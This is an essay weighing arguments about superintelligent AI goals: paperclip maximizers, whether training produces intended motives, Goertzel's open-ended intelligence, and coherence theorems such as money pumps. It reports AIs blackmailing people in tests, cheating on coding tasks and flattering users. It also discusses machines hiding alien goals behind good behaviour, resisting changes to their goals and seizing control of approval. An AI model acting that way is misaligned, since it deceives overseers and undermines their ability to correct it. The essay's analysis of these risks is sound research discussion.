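I think the charge of using two meanings fails against Muehlhauser in particular, because he uses "optimization power" throughout. A machine that can achieve its goals in a very broad range of environments can already plan around a power cut, and that definition doesn't require it to judge its final goals. But Müller and Cannon also ask what such a machine would do if it did start to reflect on its goals, and that question doesn't depend on definitions.

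### Reconsidering a goal

Häggström imagines somebody prompting a paperclip maximizer to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The maximizer can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from adopting each, and by that standard the goal it already has is nearly always better.

He does describe an exception. A more powerful AI, which can read the machine's code, orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the other AI will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine works out which choice leads to more paperclips and gives up its goal. (Häggström notes that this may not work on an agent that follows a newer and controversial decision theory, designed partly to resist blackmail.)

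The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that wants paperclips couldn't see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure of value. Häggström answered that if the machine switched goals for this reason, its goal all along had been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

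The circularity matters more for the newer version of the argument. The paperclip maximizer has a single goal by which to judge other goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI to have many odd preferences, and it might not be clear which of these the AI should use to judge the rest. Häggström thinks people change their aims partly because they don't clearly know their final goals, if they have any, so they try out different ones. A machine with similarly muddled drives might do the same.

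Yudkowsky and Soares can allow that an AI's goals might change. They tell a story about two intelligent birds who care deeply that the number of stones in a nest is prime. One hopes that aliens who learn to edit their own minds will see what they are missing and give themselves a sense of humor and correct nests. The other accepts that aliens might want to change and grow, but asks why they would pick those exact changes. A machine with unstable goals could likewise end up with almost any goals. Reflection would reliably lead to goals that people welcome only if something made the goals of all reflective minds converge.

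Moral truth might do that, but Häggström points out that three claims would have to be true. An objectively true morality would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover it, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he doubts that they are all true, but he grants that most of his case fails if they are.

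Even then, people might not survive. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality tells agents to maximize pleasure. A machine that followed that morality would rearrange matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very far from the best arrangement. Häggström also discusses a middle case, suggested to him by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which reflection leads every mind to one of a few possible goals. The builders would then have to start the machine close enough to a good goal for reflection to lead it there.

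Häggström can't rule out the Tall Order, so he concludes that it lowers the risk without removing it. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%, which is serious but far from almost certain. Müller and Cannon accept that powerful instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and say they could well be wrong about the rest.

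### Minds made from human material

People will also influence what an AI wants before it can reflect on anything. Goertzel, once head of research at the Singularity Institute, recalls hearing there that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. He thinks this is probably true, but that choosing a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult. He expects people to make "mind children" instead, which start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

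In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope responds to Yudkowsky's argument that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Pope expects AIs to occupy a small corner too, since real data usually fills very little of the space it could fill. For example, almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, but a camera pointed at almost anything produces a recognizable picture. AIs learn mostly from human writing, by processes that Pope considers fairly similar to human learning.

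This is a convincing reply to anyone who simply counts the possible goals and notes that few are good, but it doesn't show that human material will bring a machine's goals close enough to human ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares address the point in *If AIs are trained on human data…* and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much". They compare it to waiting for monkeys with typewriters to produce Shakespeare. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors improves the chances astronomically, but they are still hopeless. To predict text, an AI has to learn a lot about how people use the word "kindness", but it doesn't follow that the AI will steer toward kindness in exactly the sense people mean.

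The distinction between learning about kindness and being kind is sound, but the analogy of the typing monkeys adds nothing to it. We can calculate that the monkeys' chances are hopeless because they hit the keys at random. Nobody can do that calculation for an AI trained on human writing, and Goertzel's objection is that such an AI isn't random.

### Whether you get what you train for

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that training shapes an AI's behavior far more closely than evolution shaped ours. They point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the process that trains a neural network, adjusts all of the network's parameters.

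They think human learning is a closer comparison than evolution. If everyone in a culture considers it immoral to lend money at interest, you can reliably predict that a person raised there will too. They conclude, "You do get what you train for."

This weakens the comparison with evolution a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares often point out how little people care about spreading their genes. They asked over 1,500 people online whether they would pay $1 for a million children to be born next year with one of their chromosomes. A parent passes on 23 chromosomes to each child, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 43,000 children. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 21,739, because they divide by 46.) Only about 51% said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, but Barnett and colleagues can still say that it shows how loosely a genome controls what an adult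 wants. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the same difference between genomes and parameters in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, but they treat it as one more way an AI is unlike an evolved animal.

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained…* gives a better argument, which doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose an AI is trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colors, or getting approving looks from its owner. Any of these motives would get the barn painted. If they all produce the same behavior in training, they all earn the same reward, so fine control over the parameters doesn't help to choose between them. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* observes that rival theories about what AIs will want are justified in the same way, since each describes a motive that training would reinforce.

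Barnett and colleagues could answer that the same is true of a child. Someone who grows up condemning moneylenders may only fear disapproval, yet we can still predict fairly well what they will do as an adult, as long as their situation resembles the one they grew up in. The worry is that a superhuman AI could change its situation, for instance by taking control of whatever produces the approval.

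Barnett and colleagues also object to the suspicion that an AI's good behavior hides other goals. Without specific evidence, nobody seriously suspects that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, even though many possible goals could lead somebody to share food. They see no more reason to suspect AIs that behave well every day with millions of people, often in situations that never came up in training.

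Unlike the AI, the coworker in the cookie example wasn't rewarded over and over until the friendly behavior appeared. Suppose that a machine that cares about people would pass a friendliness test 99% of the time, and one that only wants approval would pass 95% of the time. If you thought the two equally likely beforehand, a pass changes the odds only to 99 to 95. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise warn that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

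But this reply makes their own theory harder to test, which is Barnett and colleagues' main complaint. If good behavior isn't evidence against alien goals, it is fair to ask what would be. One reader of their essay argued that some risks have to be argued for logically, because the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. That is reasonable, but such an argument mostly shows that something could happen, and more is needed to show that it almost certainly will. The most informative tests would use situations where different motives lead to different behavior, such as when flattery would win more approval than honest help.

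Yudkowsky and Soares give some examples of AIs behaving badly, such as blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are distinctly human, so they fit "human drives" better than alien ones. They add that anyone who would accept humans with greatly enhanced intelligence should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans.

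Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction. The reader argued that a superintelligent person would also pose a high risk of disaster, because that person's preferences would differ from other people's and would probably be selfish. This is a good defense of Muehlhauser, because he claimed only that the machine would optimize for something other than what humans want, and a tyrant would do that too.

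In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He thinks the concern about alien motives is serious, especially for a machine that optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals. Even human-like motives could be dangerous in such a machine if they had minor flaws. But he doesn't think people need to build machines like that, and he is less worried about the moderately capable systems that he expects to help with safety research. If he is right, how hard a machine optimizes matters more than whether its motives are human or alien.

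## The reply that superhuman minds may not be optimizers

How hard a superhuman mind optimizes matters only if it optimizes at all, which Goertzel doubted. In a 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, he said that calling such a mind an "optimization power" was like a dog calling a human an "eating and mating power". A dog can make sense of some human behavior in those terms, but not of why people play the violin or fill in tax returns. Goertzel said he would bet that most of a supermind's behavior and inner workings will be equally hard to explain with concepts that matter to humans, such as optimization.

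The analogy combines three claims:

- Optimization explains only part of what such a mind does.
- The mind doesn't work by searching through its options for the best one.
- Human concepts in general will fail to fit it.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A tree counts as an optimizing system under Flint's definition, although no part of it compares options. A woman playing chess at lunch searches for the best move, but that explains very little of the rest of her life. The claim about human concepts is by far the most sweeping, because it would rule out words like "kind" and "cooperative" as well as "optimizing".

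The claim about inner workings weakens Muehlhauser's argument the least, because his definition of optimization power doesn't depend on how the agent works internally. Natural selection produced the eye without considering any options, and a machine could likewise be very good at achieving its goals without an internal search.

### Minds whose goals form as they develop

In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) says he still defines intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments when he is building AI systems. But he doubts that this definition will seem relevant to those systems' descendants in a thousand years. He prefers an idea from *Open Ended Intelligence*, by Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), two researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels.

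Weinbaum and Veitas object that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an environment and a goal. In their view, intelligence starts earlier, when a problem first takes shape. When two strangers meet, for example, neither may know what the other wants, and what each wants may form as they interact. Giving the agent one all-purpose goal wouldn't help, because anything it did for one part of that goal would work against another part.

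They therefore ask how something becomes an intelligent agent. They call this process individuation, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term for the way a distinct thing forms out of parts that didn't previously belong together. For example, in a room full of people who speak different languages, people soon give up on those they can't understand and talk more to those they can. Groups form without anyone planning them, and these groups then influence who talks to whom.

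Weinbaum and Veitas think values form much as prices do in a large market. Sellers may start with very different prices for the same goods, but the prices move closer together as buyers and sellers compare them. The resulting price guides everybody's behavior, though nobody chose it.

Weinbaum and Veitas call the identity of an individual formed this way fluid. A choir that replaces a few singers every year is recognizably the same from one season to the next, but after thirty years it may have none of its original singers or songs. They think most individuals are like this, and that a fixed identity is a special case in which change has almost stopped. Their most significant example of open-ended intelligence is natural evolution.

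Goertzel applies the theory to machines. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor to OpenCog that he is building. It quotes a talk in which he says that an intelligent system tries both to keep itself in existence and to become something beyond itself. Such a system may, in his view, develop a goal and act for a time roughly as if it were maximizing it, until the goal fades and another replaces it. He says his own life has gone much like this.

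Goertzel also draws a comparison with childhood. A child gets better at stacking blocks, but also loses interest in them and starts to care about other things. In 2015 he argued that a machine built to keep maximizing its original goals no matter what would never develop in this sense. In 2025, under the heading "Intelligence Isn't Just Optimization", he accused Yudkowsky of treating intelligence as pure mathematics, cut off from the experience, bodies and social life that shape actual minds.

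Goertzel's evidence about people is reasonably good. Their goals change all the time and only partly control what they do, and economists have struggled to fit utility functions even to buying and selling. He accepts that you could probably find some utility function to match whatever a finite system does, but compares this to adding epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy, the extra circles that made an Earth-centered model match the observed movements of the planets.

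This is a fair warning about the phrase "optimizing the world for something". If the "something" can be whatever the machine does, we can't use the phrase to predict anything. It is informative only if the goal is simpler to describe than the behavior.

The argument is harder to extend from people to machines. Goertzel himself says that OpenCog's design is far more goal-driven than any human. He predicts that its first goals will help get it started and that its self-organization will later play a part in redefining them. He also says that children's interests change partly because certain genes take effect at certain stages of growth. A machine has no such genes, so it might change in different ways, or hardly at all.

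The theory also allows for a paperclip maximizer. Weinbaum and Veitas present their theory as a complement to the usual definition of intelligence. They say that values sometimes become stable, and that the usual definition then accounts well for behavior. A fluid identity may also change very slowly. If a machine's goal took ten thousand years to drift from paperclips to something else, it would be practically fixed over a human lifetime.

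### Scoring a mind without a goal

A theory of intelligence that doesn't assume given goals needs a way to measure intelligence. Weinbaum and Veitas sketch a measure that combines integration and operational complexity, but they don't specify how to combine them.

Suppose four drummers are each equally likely to strike or rest on every beat. That is one bit of uncertainty per drummer, or four bits if you count them separately. Integration is this total minus the uncertainty about the group as a whole. If the drummers ignore each other, the group has four bits of uncertainty, so integration is zero. If they all play in unison, the group has only one bit of uncertainty, so integration is three bits. If they form two independent pairs that each play in unison, integration is two bits.

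You calculate operational complexity by dividing the group in two and measuring how many bits of information one part gives about the other. You average this over all the ways of separating one drummer from the rest, do the same for two drummers, and add the averages.

| The four drummers | Integration (bits) | Operational complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore each other | 0 | 0 |
| Play as two pairs | 2 | 2.33 |
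| Play in unison | 3 | 2 |

The pairs get the highest complexity score because they are coordinated without all doing the same thing, which is roughly what Weinbaum and Veitas are looking for. (They write that unconnected agents have the highest operational complexity, but their formula gives such agents zero, since one part reveals nothing about the other.)

Calculating these numbers doesn't require knowing what the drummers want, so the method could work for a mind with no lasting goal. But the numbers also don't depend on what the drummers can do. Four people with the launch keys to a nuclear missile could score the same as four people with drums. A machine with a modest score might therefore be more dangerous than one with a huge score. Weinbaum and Veitas list measurement among their open problems and aren't sure that individuation can be quantified.

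### What the dog gets right

A dog can use its own concepts to predict some of what people do, such as going to the kitchen in the evening and refusing to give up a steak. A description can also miss most of a creature's life and still include the part that matters to you. A cow that thought of humans as an "eating power" would know nothing of music, law or mathematics, but she would correctly predict that humans would eat her.

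In the same way, a superhuman mind might spend nearly all its time on activities no human could name. If it spent the rest getting energy and land, that could be enough to kill people. The claim that optimization explains only part of such a mind is therefore a good reason for modesty about it, but not much of a reason to feel safe.

Goertzel also uses the dog comparison against instrumental convergence, saying that expecting superhuman minds to want survival and resources is a bit like a dog expecting every cleverer creature to live for "sex, meat, and running around in the fields". He thinks that advanced technology will make resources abundant and change what minds want, in ways that are hard to foresee. That is possible, but every computer uses energy, whatever it is computing, so a machine's need for energy isn't a human projection.

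The analogy is also unfair to Muehlhauser in one respect, because eating and mating are particular goals, whereas "optimizing" leaves the goal open. A closer equivalent would be a dog that thinks humans are good at getting what they want. This dog would be right about violinists and accountants, even though it had no idea what either was trying to do. A concept this general is more likely to apply to a very strange mind, but you can't predict much with it until you know what that mind wants.

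### If no human concept fits

If human concepts in general don't fit superhuman minds, predictions that such minds will be kind fail along with predictions that they will be dangerous. Goertzel partly accepts this. He says we can't know whether advanced machines that are indifferent to people would harm us, any more than ants can predict whether humans settling a new continent will destroy their colonies. The machines might go somewhere we can't even detect and leave us alone. A reader of the 2012 dialogue argued that nobody knows which goals are compatible with great optimizing power, so we have no reason to think that such power by itself makes a mind more or less likely to pursue what we value.

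Yet Goertzel himself predicted in 2025 that an intelligence able to improve itself beyond the human level would naturally tend toward "complexity, nuance, and relational adaptability". He thinks it would be unlikely to combine a deep understanding of the universe with the stubborn pursuit of a single goal. But nuance is as much a human concept as optimization is, so he may be projecting a human trait onto a superhuman mind, much as a dog might expect a superior being to be loyal.

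He could make his view consistent by giving up the claim that human concepts in general will fail, and saying instead that some will fit better than others and that optimization is not one of the best. He comes close to this in 2015, when he picks out "self-organizing complex adaptive systems" as the human concept most likely to seem relevant to future machines. This position is reasonable, but it needs evidence that self-organization will describe superhuman minds better than optimization does, and so far he has mostly offered an intuition.

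Even if Goertzel is right about complexity and nuance, people could still fare badly. Evolution is the standard example of an open-ended process, and Goertzel calls it "extremely cruel and wasteful". Weinbaum and Veitas say that the final results of open-ended intelligence seem inherently unpredictable, which makes it hard to direct toward a useful purpose. Goertzel and colleagues note that Hyperon's design isn't limited to human levels of ethics or compassion. They mean that it could do better than people, but without that limit it might also do worse.

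So expecting a superhuman machine to be nuanced is still a reason to doubt that it will be obsessed with paperclips, but it doesn't show that the machine will be benevolent. Goertzel is more careful here than his tone suggests. He agrees that nobody can be certain AGI won't lead to human extinction, and says only that the designs he favors make good outcomes more likely.

Not knowing what a mind will do also doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. People need a narrow range of temperatures, the right air and enough food. A mind that rebuilt much of the planet for reasons nobody could understand would probably ruin at least one of these, even if it had no hostility to people. Goertzel's best answer is again that people will raise the first AGIs. But he then has to predict that this upbringing will still matter when the machines are far more capable than people, and he has no basis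 for that prediction if no human concept fits their minds.

### Whether minds converge on optimizing

In the last round of his exchange with Goertzel, Muehlhauser replied to the dog analogy with one sentence, which referred readers to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro on how advanced systems converge toward optimizing.

The usual reasoning is that conflicting preferences are wasteful. A machine that builds a dam on Monday because it wants electricity, and removes it on Tuesday because it wants a free-flowing river, ends up with neither. If it can rewrite its own program, it has a reason to settle the conflict, and after settling enough of them it will behave as if it had a single consistent goal. Coherence arguments, which try to prove that any agent without such a goal loses out by its own standards, are disputed. A machine with a settled goal does have a reason to keep it,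 but the reasoning has a gap for a mind like the one Goertzel describes, whose preferences are still forming and which may have no fixed standard for deciding what counts as waste.

In 2015, Goertzel responded to a later paper by Omohundro on the drives that AI systems would tend to share. He imagines two machines competing by designing their own successors. One can build anything it can think of, while the other will build only successors that continue its identity. The second machine has fewer designs to choose from, so it will probably lose. He thinks a machine that insisted on keeping the same utility function would have a similar handicap.

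A fixed goal is less of a handicap than Goertzel suggests, because a machine can pass on its goal to a successor that is otherwise completely different. The winner in his story is also a strange example of a mind beyond optimization, because it optimizes for power when it chooses the most powerful successor it could build. If machines like this won every contest, the result might be worse for people than a machine that maximizes paperclips. Goertzel doesn't think a simple competition between AGIs is very likely, so his view doesn't depend on this argument.

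Another answer to Goertzel, which doesn't require minds to converge on anything, is that a system whose goals keep changing can still steer very well toward whichever goal it has at the moment. Suppose a driver sets off for the airport, decides halfway there to go to the stadium, and then changes his mind again and goes to the beach. His drive scores badly as an attempt to reach the airport, and Goertzel is right that no single destination explains it. But he drove skillfully the whole time, and his car was just as dangerous to anyone in its path as if he had kept to one destination.

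The danger depends on how long each goal lasts compared with the time needed to do something irreversible. A machine that changed goals every few seconds would achieve very little. But if it spent a year turning farmland into computer centers and then lost interest, the farms would still be gone, and it could use the computers for its next goal. Goertzel and colleagues intend Hyperon to be open-ended but also to achieve complex goals in complex environments, so it has to keep at least some of its goals long enough to carry them out.

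A machine whose goals change can be more or less dangerous than one with a fixed goal. If each new goal had an independent 1% chance of leading to disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over a hundred goals would be about 63%. But people might be able to influence which goal the machine adopts next, whereas a machine with a fixed goal would have a reason to stop them from changing it.

### What would count for or against Goertzel

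Researchers could test Goertzel's view by comparing predictions of an AI system's behavior based on a short description of its goal with predictions based on its history and surroundings. The view would gain support if the goal-based predictions got worse as systems became more capable and freer to change themselves. It would gain more support if systems often replaced long-standing goals and no deeper goal explained the change.

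It would count against him if more capable systems kept the same target for longer and found more ways around obstacles, or if a system that could edit its own goals chose to protect them. These results, like findings about how consistent AI systems' errors are, would bear mainly on whether optimization explains most of what a system does. Researchers would have to examine a system's internal workings to find out whether it was searching through options.

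Failing to understand a machine's inner workings wouldn't support Goertzel's view, because you can know where a friend is going without understanding his choice of streets. It also wouldn't count much against his view if today's systems stuck to their tasks. In 2015 he described explicit goals as scaffolding for the early stages, which superintelligent machines will probably leave behind as they modify themselves. He suggested using simulations and experiments with AIs below the human level to study when a cooperative system might turn on its makers, and researchers could study changing goals in the same way. But he would first have to say how capable a system must be before he expects it to outgrow its goals. If it must be "vastly smarter than humans", as he put it in 2015, the decisive test would come when a wrong answer could be disastrous.

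## Whether capable agents must act like maximizers

In his one-sentence answer to Goertzel, Muehlhauser pointed to a claim that people in the field have often treated as a theorem. The claim is that a sufficiently advanced machine will behave as if it were maximizing a utility function, because otherwise it would lose something it wants. In the broadest sense this is true of everything, including rocks, so we learn nothing about advanced machines from it. A narrower version would be quite informative, but nobody has proved it.

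### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explains the first problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any system, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point for whatever the system would do in each possible situation and 0 for anything else. The system always gets the highest possible score, so it counts as a utility maximizer.

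One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it twitches left, right and left again, which is one of eight possible sequences of three twitches. The made-up function gives this sequence 3 points and every other sequence 2 or fewer. Nobody can exploit the robot, since it is hard to see what it has to lose.

The same trick makes a score in bits uninformative. If you rank outcomes after the fact and put the actual one at the top, a driver who flips a coin at each of twenty junctions gets 20 bits for whatever route he ends up taking.

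Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligence that only twitches. But that is a fact about the people who build machines, and it doesn't follow from the machine's intelligence alone. In principle, a machine could know exactly how to change the world and never act on that knowledge.

He makes a similar point about the fragility of value. If a utility function assigns 1 to some histories of the universe and 0 to others, a slight error in it might mean only that somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The frightening examples involve functions that already describe a machine with goals and are wrong about something large, such as whether people care if their experiences are real.

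One reader of Shah's post replied that most of these made-up functions describe machines that nobody could build. A machine that responded arbitrarily to every possible history would need an enormous table of responses. After 300 yes-or-no observations there are about 10⁹⁰ possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine must therefore follow some simpler pattern. This is correct, but the pattern needn't be a goal. For example, a random number generator connected to a motor can make a robot twitch without giving it a goal.

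### When a goal shortens the description

Robin Hanson had noticed the problem ten years earlier, in a comment on *Optimization*. He wrote that without some limit on which preferences are plausible, we might explain any behavior as optimizing some preferences. He added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

Yudkowsky answers by imagining a message that describes what a system did. Starting with the system's goal and how powerful it is is worthwhile only if this makes the whole message shorter. Otherwise, "there is no predictive benefit to viewing a system as an optimization process".

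Suppose you watch your friend make ten drives from different parts of the city. Each drive passes twenty junctions with two ways out, so listing all his turns takes 200 bits. If he was going to the airport every time, and the city has about a thousand possible destinations, you can name the airport in 10 bits, and anybody with a map can work out the turns.

If the driver takes the wrong turn at one junction in ten, you also have to say where he went wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per junction in an efficient code, or 94 bits in total. With a few more bits to state his error rate, the whole message is about 107 bits long, still much shorter than 200. But if he goes wrong half the time, the corrections alone take 200 bits, so stating his destination doesn't shorten the message.

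The made-up utility function fails this test because you have to list every turn to state it, and that list is the message you were trying to shorten.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky compares describing a system as an optimizer to running a business, which has to earn more than it spends. You use some of your evidence to work out what the system wants and how powerful it is, and these estimates must then predict more than the evidence you used to make them. There must also be no better description that leaves out goals, as there is for the coin that always lands heads.

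In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky said that most things we usefully call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we spend observing them. From this we can work out how fast a mind like Goertzel's would have to change before the description stopped being useful. If your friend drove perfectly but changed his destination once during every drive, you would have to name twenty destinations to describe ten drives. That would take 200 bits, the same as listing the turns. If each drive had 200 junctions, naming the destinations would still take far fewer bits than listing the turns. So a mind with shifting goals can still pass the test if it does enough between changes.

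### A robot and its charger

"Agents and Devices" (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, made the comparison formal. One kind of explanation treats the system as a device that turns inputs into outputs by some rule, and the other treats it as an agent that chooses actions to serve a goal. You give each kind a starting probability, then update it by Bayes' rule based on how well it predicts what the system does.

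In a simplified case, a robot stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid. A charger appears directly above it, below it, to its left or to its right, and the robot moves one square. A device is a table with one fixed move for each position of the charger, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible devices. An agent has one of four goals: to reach the charger, the square opposite it, or the next square clockwise or counterclockwise from it. An agent always reaches its target. Suppose we initially consider devices and agents equally likely, and likewise all the tables and all the goals.

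The charger appears on the left, and the robot moves left. A quarter of the tables fit this move, and so does one of the four goals, so the odds are still even. Next the charger appears above, and the robot moves up. Only one table in sixteen fits both moves, but the goal of reaching the charger still fits, so the odds are now 4 to 1 in favor of an agent. Once the robot has reached the charger in all four positions, the odds are 64 to 1.

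If you then repeat one of those positions, the odds don't change, because the one remaining table predicts the move as well as the goal does. Evidence of a goal comes from new situations, such as a closed bridge on the way to the airport.

A fairer comparison would include the rule "move toward the charger" among the devices and give it more weight than an arbitrary table. In this tiny world, a robot following that rule behaves the same as one trying to reach the charger. Their behavior can differ on a larger grid with walls, where a robot trying to reach the charger may have to start by moving away from it.

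Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure a degree of goal-directedness instead of a probability. Their measure is how much better you can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. To make the prediction, they assume the goal and a level of success, and otherwise spread the probabilities as evenly as possible. The most even spread is the one with maximum entropy, so the measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness.

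Suppose the robot reaches the charger 70% of the time. The prediction then gives 0.7 to the charger's direction and 0.1 to each of the others, whereas a random guess gives 0.25 to all four. The average improvement, in bits per move, is:

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 1.04 − 0.40 = 0.64

A robot that always reached the charger would score 2 bits, and one that moved at random would score 0. A robot whose steering had jammed so that it always went up would reach the charger a quarter of the time and also score 0.

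But the jammed robot scores the full 2 bits for the goal of being in the top square. If every conceivable goal is allowed, any robot that behaves predictably will get the maximum score for one of them, so calling it an optimizer is trivial again. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which goals to consider. That is a reasonable requirement, but it means that the mathematics alone doesn't determine what counts as an optimizer.

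These scores don't measure danger either. A robot that always finds its charger has the highest possible score and may never do anything else.

### Paying to go in circles

The claim that advanced machines will have goals is therefore informative only if those goals help predict what the machines do. The usual argument that they will have such goals comes from Steve Omohundro. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces it to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility maximization from a lack of vulnerabilities. As with the machine that builds a dam and then removes it, a machine that can improve itself has a reason to remove any flaw that makes it lose something it values, until it is left with a single utility function.

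The standard example of such a flaw is a money pump. Suppose a machine is choosing a site for its computers. It prefers Oslo to Lima, Lima to Cairo and Cairo to Oslo, and it will pay $1,000 for any move to a site it prefers. It starts in Oslo with $10,000. A trader offers it Cairo, then Lima, then Oslo, and it pays each time, ending up back in Oslo with $7,000. If the trader keeps repeating these offers, the machine has $1,000 left after nine trades, and a tenth leaves it in Cairo with nothing.

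A machine that noticed this would have a reason to change at least one of the three preferences. Yudkowsky observes in *Optimization* that natural selection can cycle similarly, when one version of a gene beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. He doesn't count this as optimization, and he calls going through such cycles stupid unless the stages are valuable in themselves.

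One of his readers showed why that exception is important by describing a jailer who comes every few hours and offers a prisoner food, water or a good book. The prisoner picks something different each time, but his preferences aren't circular, because his needs change. After he has eaten, for example, he wants a drink.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) compares the victim of a money pump to an airline passenger. A passenger who buys a return ticket ends up back home with less money, but she doesn't feel cheated, because she wanted the trip. Likewise, if the machine likes having been in three cities, it has spent its $3,000 well. An outsider who calls the payments a loss is assuming that the machine cares about where it ends up and how much money it has left.

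Even if the agent cares about money, it isn't obvious what it should change. By its own preferences, each of the three trades was worth more than $1,000. It can conclude that its preferences were mistaken because the money is gone, or that the money was well spent because every trade was an improvement.

Shah objects that Omohundro assumes an intelligent machine has goals, which is the point in dispute. In a later paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world, and then argues that such a system will come to maximize a utility function. This may be right about machines with goals, but it gives no reason to think that an intelligent machine must have any.

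### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The most the circular trades could show is that an advanced machine won't have circular preferences. To get from there to a utility function, people usually cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It concerns an agent's preferences among gambles, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one result, and it has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
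- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same is true for any other odds.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

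Continuity means, for example, that your friend should prefer the highway to the back roads if its chance of getting you there an hour early is high enough, and the back roads if that chance is low enough.

You can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet all four conditions. This representation is useful mainly because it is compact. Ten outcomes can be paired in 45 ways and combined into infinitely many gambles, but ten numbers are enough to determine the agent's preferences among all of them.

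The theorem allows the ten numbers to take any values, so even a person who would rather miss every flight can satisfy all four conditions. In a world without chance, the only substantial requirement would be a consistent ranking. The theorem therefore can't be a reason to think that a superhuman AI would still be dangerous in such a world.

Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* gives the standard result that a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms *can be represented* as maximizing expected utility. The result leaves open whether she calculates anything.

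Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also implies nothing about losing money, which is Thornley's main complaint. He reviewed the results people cite as "coherence theorems", meaning proofs that an agent is liable to choose something worse by its own standards unless you can represent it as a maximizer. None of them proves this. Several, including a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, have the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's and don't involve losses.

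Other arguments do involve losses but don't cover preferences. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. You might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. You have then spent $1.20 to receive exactly $1, whether or not it rains. Dutch book arguments like this one are a good reason to have consistent probabilities, but they don't restrict what you want.

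The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to showing that capable agents must act like maximizers. It connects maximizing expected utility with avoiding policies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

You could still defend the four conditions one at a time, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson does with money-pump arguments in a 2022 book. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. So if an advanced machine could safely have incomplete preferences, those three arguments would fail too.

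### The egg and the wedding album

An agent can violate completeness even if it always chooses something when it has to. In one of Thornley's examples, you don't care which of two pots of ten dollars you get, so adding a dollar to either pot will make you prefer that one. But suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. Adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer it, as it would if you were indifferent. Thornley calls this lack of both preference and indifference a preferential gap, and an agent that has one can't be represented as maximizing expected utility.

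The economists Karni and Vierø quote von Neumann and Morgenstern as saying that it may even be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally desirable.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose you own the egg and he offers you the album for it. You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you may accept. Then he offers you the egg back if you give him the album and $100. You don't prefer the album to an egg that costs you $100, so you may accept again. If you make both trades, you end up with the egg you started with and $100 less.

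You may accept both offers, but your preferences don't require you to. Thornley suggests a rule of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. When you took the album, you turned down the egg. An egg that costs you $100 is worse than the egg you turned down, so you keep the album.

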